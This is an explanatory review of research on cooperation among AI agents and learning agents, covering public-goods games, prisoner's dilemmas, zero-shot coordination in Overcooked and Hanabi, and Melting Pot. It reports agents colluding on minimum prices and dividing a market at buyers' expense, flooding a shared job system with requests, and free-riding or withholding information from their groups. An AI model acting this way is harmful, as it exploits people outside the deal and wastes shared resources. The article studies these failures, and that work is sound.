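Anthropic also tested whether an agent could notice that one of its four sources was lying. Nobody warned the agent, but the sources' reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

These tests measure skill more than willingness to give something up. The skill still matters for cooperation, because an agent needs to recognise liars to avoid being exploited by them.

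### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of a model often act alike even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a fantasy game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

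In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always make the same choice can't exploit each other, though they can still both defect. In a repeated version of the game, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

Agents that act alike can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a group of people, some would probably have waited. Agents that acted alike also easily kept prices high in a pricing game.

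Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It suggests giving them a shared forum where they can agree on rules. Training in a population wouldn't by itself remove the problem, because a developer could still pick one agent from it and run thousands of copies.

### Two readings of the results

Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". Language models have learned what people wrote about norms and reputations, but may lack the disposition that people developed by living with them. Anthropic therefore calls for environments that put agents under the kind of social pressure people evolved under, and for new social systems designed for agents that can copy and improve themselves. The first proposal is close to Softmax's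 view, and the second is close to the case for better rules.

The same results also support a more optimistic reading. Truces went from uncommon to nearly universal between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that groups of more intelligent models were better at pooling facts. If ordinary development produced these gains, more of it might solve much of the problem. But Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, shared code better than Mythos Preview, so general capability can't be the whole explanation.

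The improvement weakens the argument that models need a new kind of training to learn to cooperate. But its cause could be greater intelligence, better training of individual character, or practice with other agents that Anthropic hasn't described. Separating the effect of practice from the other two would require comparing models that differ only in that practice. The truces were also between copies of the same model, which may understand each other more easily than agents from different companies would.

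### Giving the same whatever the risk

An agent can also look cooperative because it follows a fixed habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game for six players who each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a probability *p* that a disaster destroys everything the players have kept.

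If the players split the target equally, each gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of 40 × (1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* is 1/2, so on average the group does better by giving nothing when the risk is lower and by reaching the target when it is higher. When *p* is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, so giving helps nobody.

Four of the five models still gave at zero risk. The researchers then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered.

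| Average given, out of 40 | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating a selfish goal made three of the models give much less when giving was pointless, so they could recognise that it was. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Without the stated goal, every model except Grok gave about the same amount at every risk above zero. When asked separately, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually identified which choice paid more on average, but this hardly affected what they gave. A strong dislike of risk could explain giving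 20 units at 10% risk, but it can't explain giving anything when there is no risk.

The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. When five scripted partners gave nothing, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 8 units and stopped once the target was out of reach. Qwen3-235B gave another 12 units after that point.

Behaviour that works among copies of one model can also fail in a group of different models. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target because each agent gave exactly its share. When a Qwen agent, which usually gave nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues tested models that companies might choose to run in large numbers, and more capable models may adapt better.

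### Cooperation that depends on a word

In some older models, cooperation depended on what the choices were called. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against themselves. With choices named "Cooperate" and "Defect", Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round. They still cooperated in nearly every round when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the choices "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to 36–52%. In six other social dilemmas with these neutral names and random payoffs, the same three models cooperated in 0–39% of rounds.

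The researchers also estimated the choice of the smaller Llama-3-8B, which usually defected, after each layer of the network. Through the early and middle layers, defection was the more likely choice. Near the end, the estimated chance of cooperating rose to 95%, then fell to 39% after the last layer. The late rise disappeared when the choices were called "Circle" and "Square". In Llama-3-70B, the estimated chance of cooperating was 82% after the last layer.

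These models date from 2024, and newer ones can cooperate without such cues. Affonso labelled the choices with arbitrary letters, yet the four most capable Claude models tested cooperated about 70% of the time. Instructions may matter more than labels for newer models. CoopEval also gave its actions neutral names but told the models to maximise their own points, and the newer models almost always defected in games played only once.

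The developer also seems to matter. In Affonso's study, the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, generation or ability to reason. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, found differences even among four Chinese developers. When their models wrote strategies that competed under selection, aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs with Qwen3-Max and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This suggests that developers can influence cooperation through training, though they may not be doing so deliberately. Between successive generations of small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google.

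### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Several experiments from 2025 suggested that models cooperate less when they reason before acting, much as Agarwal noticed in the button poll. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a single-round public goods game in which each of four players gets back half of what it contributes. The table shows how often models contributed.

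| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking** | 99% | 93% |

Most of these pairs are of different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. But GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it had to work through 15 steps first. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest, so the steps may have encouraged selfishness.

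In groups that played ten rounds, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. The partners then contributed less, and everyone earned less as a result. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a 15-round game with seven agents, who could choose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Out of 20 tokens per round, models without special training in reasoning contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7, and reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. Among o1-mini agents, 69% were free-riders who gave 5 tokens or fewer. But more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation, since o3-mini's contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest.

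The gap in cooperation between models with and without reasoning is much smaller in tests from 2026. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5% with reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that three newer reasoning models cooperated in 52–57% of rounds, compared with 43–57% for three older models without reasoning. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

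Playing repeated rounds may explain much of the change, because it lets partners retaliate. So these results don't show that newer reasoning models would contribute in Li and Shirado's single-round game.

Besides free-riding, models can fail to help even when helping has no downside for them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing carried no penalty, and the instructions were to maximise the group's total. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When a program answered every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks but often didn't share. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, reached 79% without such help. These models date from 2025.

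### When helping doesn't pay

The last round of a repeated game is a better test of a model's disposition to cooperate than earlier rounds, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Affonso told models that each game had ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, about the same as in the round before, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% to zero. De Melo and colleagues found a similar difference between models when their partners were generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation.

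*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measured more directly whether newer models help others when doing so leaves them worse off. An agent could give up 0.35 points, plus a fee, to discover a danger facing its partner. This earned the team 1 point, of which the agent received a known share. With a fee of 0.10 points, for example, the agent gained from helping only if its share was above 45%.

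GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the point where helping broke even, and always helped when its share was just above it. In cases where helping lowered the model's own payoff, Opus 4.8 helped 46.3% of the time and Fable 5 helped 97.9% of the time. All three models had correctly identified which choice gave them the higher payoff, so Fable 5 didn't help because it had misjudged the payoffs.

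In those trials, a script controlled the partner and guaranteed that helping would lead to success. Fable 5 behaved very differently in the full game, where success also depended on what the other agent did. It looked for dangers 55.6% of the time when looking was free, 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, and never when it was 0.40. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a model that nearly always reached a truce with its copies could still refuse to pay a modest fee to protect a partner.

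## Whether cooperation extends to strangers and outsiders

The Mythos 5 truces were all between copies of one model. In an open market, an agent will also meet people and agents from other companies, and its deals can affect people outside them. An agent that cooperates well with familiar partners may not understand strangers well enough to work with them. It may also cooperate with its partners in ways that harm outsiders.

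### How private conventions form

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the version Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both receive the same reward.

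One of the kitchens is a narrow ring, so two cooks going in opposite directions will collide. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well, but an agent trained by self-play settles on one direction for each part of the job. This never causes trouble in training because its partner is a copy of itself. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept pushing until the person gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

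Carroll and colleagues also trained a population together, replacing the worst agents with altered copies of the best, but these agents were just as inflexible. They got better results by recording people playing with each other, training a network to copy them, and using that network as a new agent's partner. In tests with 60 people, the new agent scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three of five kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the other two.

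Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever, and they score 1 point if they pull the same one. Agents that train together, which is called self-play, soon agree on a lever, but agents from separate training runs match only one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, strangers who both choose it score 0.9, while strangers who choose at random among the other nine average 0.11. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because agents that can agree on a lever during training score more with one worth 1 point.

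Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself but shuffles the copy's labels in each game, so the agent's lever 3 may be the copy's lever 7. The two can't coordinate using arbitrary labels, so the agent learns to pull the lever that stands out.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Self-play agents averaged 24 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.5 with agents from separate self-play runs. One agent would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take this as an instruction to play the second. Other-Play raised the score with unfamiliar agents to 15.3, training agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 17.7, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game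 club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by both methods and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Hu and colleagues also tried training a population in Hanabi, but the agents still played badly with partners from other training runs. They point out that population training would have to fail in the lever game too, since a population can agree on an arbitrary lever just as a pair can.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible strategies can be equally good by Other-Play's standard, so agents from separate training runs may still choose different ones. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result was optimal. But they concluded that the problem needed a new definition, because researchers had hoped to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

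### One learner with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe Fictitious Co-Play, a method that uses a population without letting its members agree on conventions. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting point. They saved each agent at the beginning, middle and end of its training, which gave them 96 partners with varied habits and skill. A new agent then trained with all of these partners, which stayed fixed.

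Keeping the partners separate matters because agents that share a reward are rewarded for becoming alike. Suppose 20 of 32 agents pass oncoming partners on the left and 12 on the right. An agent that passes on the right gets by 11 of its 31 partners smoothly, but it would get by 20 if it switched. If all the agents keep learning together, the minority habit disappears, and a new agent can't practise with partners who have it. Fixing the partners' behaviour also forces the new agent to adapt to them, since they won't adapt to it.

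In tests with 114 people, the agent trained this way served more soup than a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained together, and an agent trained with an imitation of human play. People also preferred it to all three. Without the unskilled early versions as training partners, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random.

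This is the mildest form of population-level training, with a single learner. One learner with varied partners may therefore be enough for working with strangers on a shared task. The result doesn't necessarily extend to social dilemmas, since both cooks always gain from the same thing. Weis and colleagues' agents did face a dilemma and also needed varied partners, but some of those partners were learning too.

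### How much variety is enough

Agents from separate training runs don't necessarily behave differently. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all their self-play agents in Overcooked concentrated on putting onions in the pot. An agent trained with such partners didn't need to learn to do this itself, and failed when paired with a partner that only served food.

The PopGen method prompts a language model to describe different ways of playing and then write a short program for each. A second model reviews each program's play and suggests corrections until the program behaves as described. The programs then serve as fixed partners for one learner.

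To separate the effect of partner variety from that of pool size, the researchers kept the pool at eight partners and the amount of training constant, and changed how many of the partners were distinct. With one distinct partner, for example, the pool held eight copies of it. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the learner's average reward with unfamiliar partners by 34%, and further additions made little difference. Every learner trained with one or two distinct partners scored about zero with at least one unfamiliar partner, but scores with the most difficult partner rose substantially when there were three or more.

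This is unusually direct evidence that variety itself helps, because nothing else about the pool changed. PopGen's advantage over other methods is less clear. The table shows average team rewards in Overcooked with four test partners. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), adds partners to a pool one at a time and rewards each for playing well with itself but badly with those already in the pool.

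| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only loads the pot** | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| **Loads and starts the pot** | 341 | 81 | 150 | 242 |
| **Fetches a dish and serves** | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| **Waits for soup and serves** | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 121 | 86 | 41 | 63 |

PopGen has the highest average mainly because of one partner. Without that partner, CoMeDi would average 88 and PopGen 47. But PopGen had the best result in all twelve comparisons in the three other games. Fictitious Co-Play may look worse here than it should, since its pool came from four training runs instead of the 32 that Strouse and colleagues used. The test partners were simple scripts, and Teiletche and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested with people.

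Varied tasks can partly substitute for varied partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many different kitchens might need more general habits, which would make self-play more useful. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many kitchens produced an agent that could work with people it had never met. This is strong evidence against the claim that a varied population of partners is necessary, because the agent trained without one.

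Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that training in varied environments doesn't fully replace training with varied partners. In one of their tasks, two agents score only if they both choose the same one of two places. When both the places and the partner were new, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts did about half as well as one that had also trained with varied partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained separately across many kitchens still differed in which way they walked round a ring-shaped kitchen.

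Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety and trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which requires some prediction of what its partner will do. They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than all five other methods, four of which had trained in those kitchens. It also adjusted to its partner's skill, for instance by filling the nearest pot when it could expect a skilled partner to help and finishing a fuller one when it couldn't.

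### Strangers with interests of their own

Adapting to partners is not enough when they can gain at an agent's expense. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 tests to study this. Agents first train together in a game and then play the same game with unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that keeping the rules the same isolates the effect of the new agents.

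Tests can place a few newcomers among the trained agents to see whether they disrupt the group, or make newcomers the majority to see whether the trained agents can fit in with their customs. A maker of self-driving cars faces both situations, because its cars may be common on one road and rare on another.

Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own rewards with "prosocial" agents that shared rewards during training. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In a stag hunt, for example, they scored about as well as selfish agents when playing with their training partners, but when playing with strangers their scores fell much closer to those of random play. They had met only cooperators in training, so they hadn't learned to protect themselves from defectors.

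The opposite happened in a game where agents pick berries and someone has to clean a polluted river. Cleaning brings no reward of its own, and only prosocial agents learned to play much better than chance. Selfish training therefore left agents unable to provide something everyone needed, but agents trained to be prosocial were open to exploitation. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfish and prosocial behaviour depending on the circumstances.

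These agents were small networks from 2021 that had trained only with each other. Their failure with strangers is more a reason to include defectors in the training pool, as Weis and colleagues did, than to avoid shared rewards.

### Language models in unfamiliar situations

Language models can talk to strangers, which should make it easier to agree on a convention or build trust. A 2024 contest tested this with Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The teams could write the program that managed things like the model's memory and instructions, but they couldn't train the model itself.

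The situations included friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and villages forming an alliance against raiders. Teams could practise on some versions, but the final tests used new settings and partners. Most tests rewarded agents for finding gains they could share with others, and some included uncooperative partners to see whether the agents could avoid being exploited.

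The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Results varied widely between situations, and in one the average was close to 0.9.

The top three agents stayed the same under every ranking method, so some ability carried over between situations. Skill at persuasion mainly set the best agents apart from the baseline. But agents generally did worse when a situation required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the part of cooperation closest to policing.

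Several teams said their agents did much better in the practice situations, so the agents may have fitted those too closely. The model was also small and sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The results can't be used to compare ways of training, because every team used the same model. The more lasting lesson for testing is that a team looking only at its practice scores would have been too confident about how its agent would treat strangers.

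### When sellers cooperate and buyers pay

Agents that work well with strangers can still harm people outside the group. Anthropic's August 2026 report gives an example from a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All the sellers paid the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit.

Suppose five sellers pay 10 for each item they sell, and each of 100 buyers will pay up to 20 for one item and chooses the cheapest. If all the sellers charge 20, each serves 20 buyers and makes a profit of 200 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 serves all the buyers and makes 900. If the others respond by dropping to 10, nobody makes a profit from then on, and after four such rounds the cut has cost the seller more than it gained. For the sellers, keeping prices high is therefore cooperation in a repeated social dilemma. The buyers together pay 1,000 more per round than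 they would at a price of 10.

Anthropic's agents began to collude almost at once when they had a private channel. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

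A public board can be enough for collusion because it lets sellers see a price cut and respond to it without talking to each other. But matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers who compete hard also end up with the same price, though one close to cost. The explicit price floors are clearer evidence.

The agents were following instructions to maximise profit, so the game doesn't show how they would treat buyers without those instructions. It also doesn't show that one kind of training is more to blame than another. But these agents would score well on a test that measured only how well the sellers cooperated. Making agents better at cooperating with strangers could make the problem worse, because sellers from different companies would find it easier to collude.

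### Generosity within groups and hostility between them

Human evolution may have linked cooperation and harm to outsiders more closely. In "The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War" (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish, and tolerant or hostile towards other groups. Altruists made sacrifices for their own group. Tolerant members gained from dealing with other groups, while hostile members missed out on those gains and made war more likely. Only members who were both altruistic and hostile fought. Groups with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' descendants replaced some of the losers.

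Fighters could spread through conquest even if they leave fewer offspring than others. In a simplified example, one group of ten has six fighters, another group of ten has two, and fighters leave 0.8 offspring each while everyone else leaves 1. In peacetime, the share of fighters across both groups falls from 40% to 35% in one generation. If the first group instead conquers the second and its offspring take over both territories, the share rises to 55%.

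Choi and Bowles simulated populations in conditions they thought likely for early humans and found that altruism and hostility to outsiders could evolve together, although neither would have lasted alone. Altruists who are never hostile are worse off for helping others and don't win any territory, while hostile members who are selfish start wars but leave the fighting to others. The simulated populations tended to be either generous and warlike or selfish and peaceful.

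This model shows how the two traits could have evolved, but it doesn't prove that they evolved that way. Anyone who wants to copy the conditions in which people became cooperative still has reason to be cautious, because conflict between groups may have been one of them. Rivalry between teams also made some language models more cooperative, mostly towards their own teammates.

Selection among groups doesn't have to produce hostility, though. Muir's hens became peaceful because he bred from the best cages, and a cage couldn't improve its chances by attacking another. In contrast, Choi and Bowles's groups could gain by destroying their neighbours. A developer can avoid rewarding such attacks by scoring each team on what it produces, not on whether it beats other teams.

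In the Melting Pot tests, Leibo and colleagues also measured how much the unfamiliar agents earned. On average, these agents earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, so agents that had shared rewards only with their own group tended to benefit outsiders too. One likely reason is that they had never met an outsider in training, so nothing had taught them to treat outsiders differently. Part of the benefit probably came from exploitation, since a defector also earns more when its partners are generous. The researchers also left out purely competitive games, where one side can gain only what the other loses.

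### Putting people in the population

Defenders of population training can reply that developers choose who belongs to the group. If developers include people among the partners, or count people's gains and losses in the reward, agents that learn to look after the group will also learn to look after people.

In the pricing example, if every seller raises its price by 1, each earns 20 more and the buyers lose 100 in total. A seller would oppose the increase if it valued the buyers' money at more than a fifth of the value it placed on its own. If it considered only the 20 buyers it served, it would have to value their money more than its own to oppose the increase. The result therefore depends on which people the reward includes as well as how much weight it gives them.

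Most of the evidence that including people helps comes from Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues found that their agent worked better with people after training with an imitation of them, and suggested adding several such imitations to a population. But people want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although onion soup is quicker. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play has trained only with partners who make onion soup, so it gets in the person's way. The paper concludes that the training pool should also include partners with preferences like this, even when those preferences lower the score.

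Real people can supply only a small part of this practice. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps, which would take one person about 19 years without a break at the speed of the human games in Strouse and colleagues' study. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on imitations of people, which can be poor. Carroll and colleagues' imitations sometimes got stuck repeating the same move, and unlike real people, they didn't learn from the agent they played with.

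A more basic limitation is that the person and the agent in these studies always shared a reward. The studies show that an agent can learn to understand people and fit in with them, but not that it will refrain from gaining at their expense when it can. Strouse and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will serve its partner's preferences or welfare.

Even a population that includes people has outsiders. If a developer added buyers to the pricing game and rewarded sellers for treating them well, the sellers might still agree to underpay a supplier whom the developer hadn't thought to include. Testing whether agents have learned a general concern for others requires a group whose interests never counted in training. None of these experiments with people tested agents with such a group.
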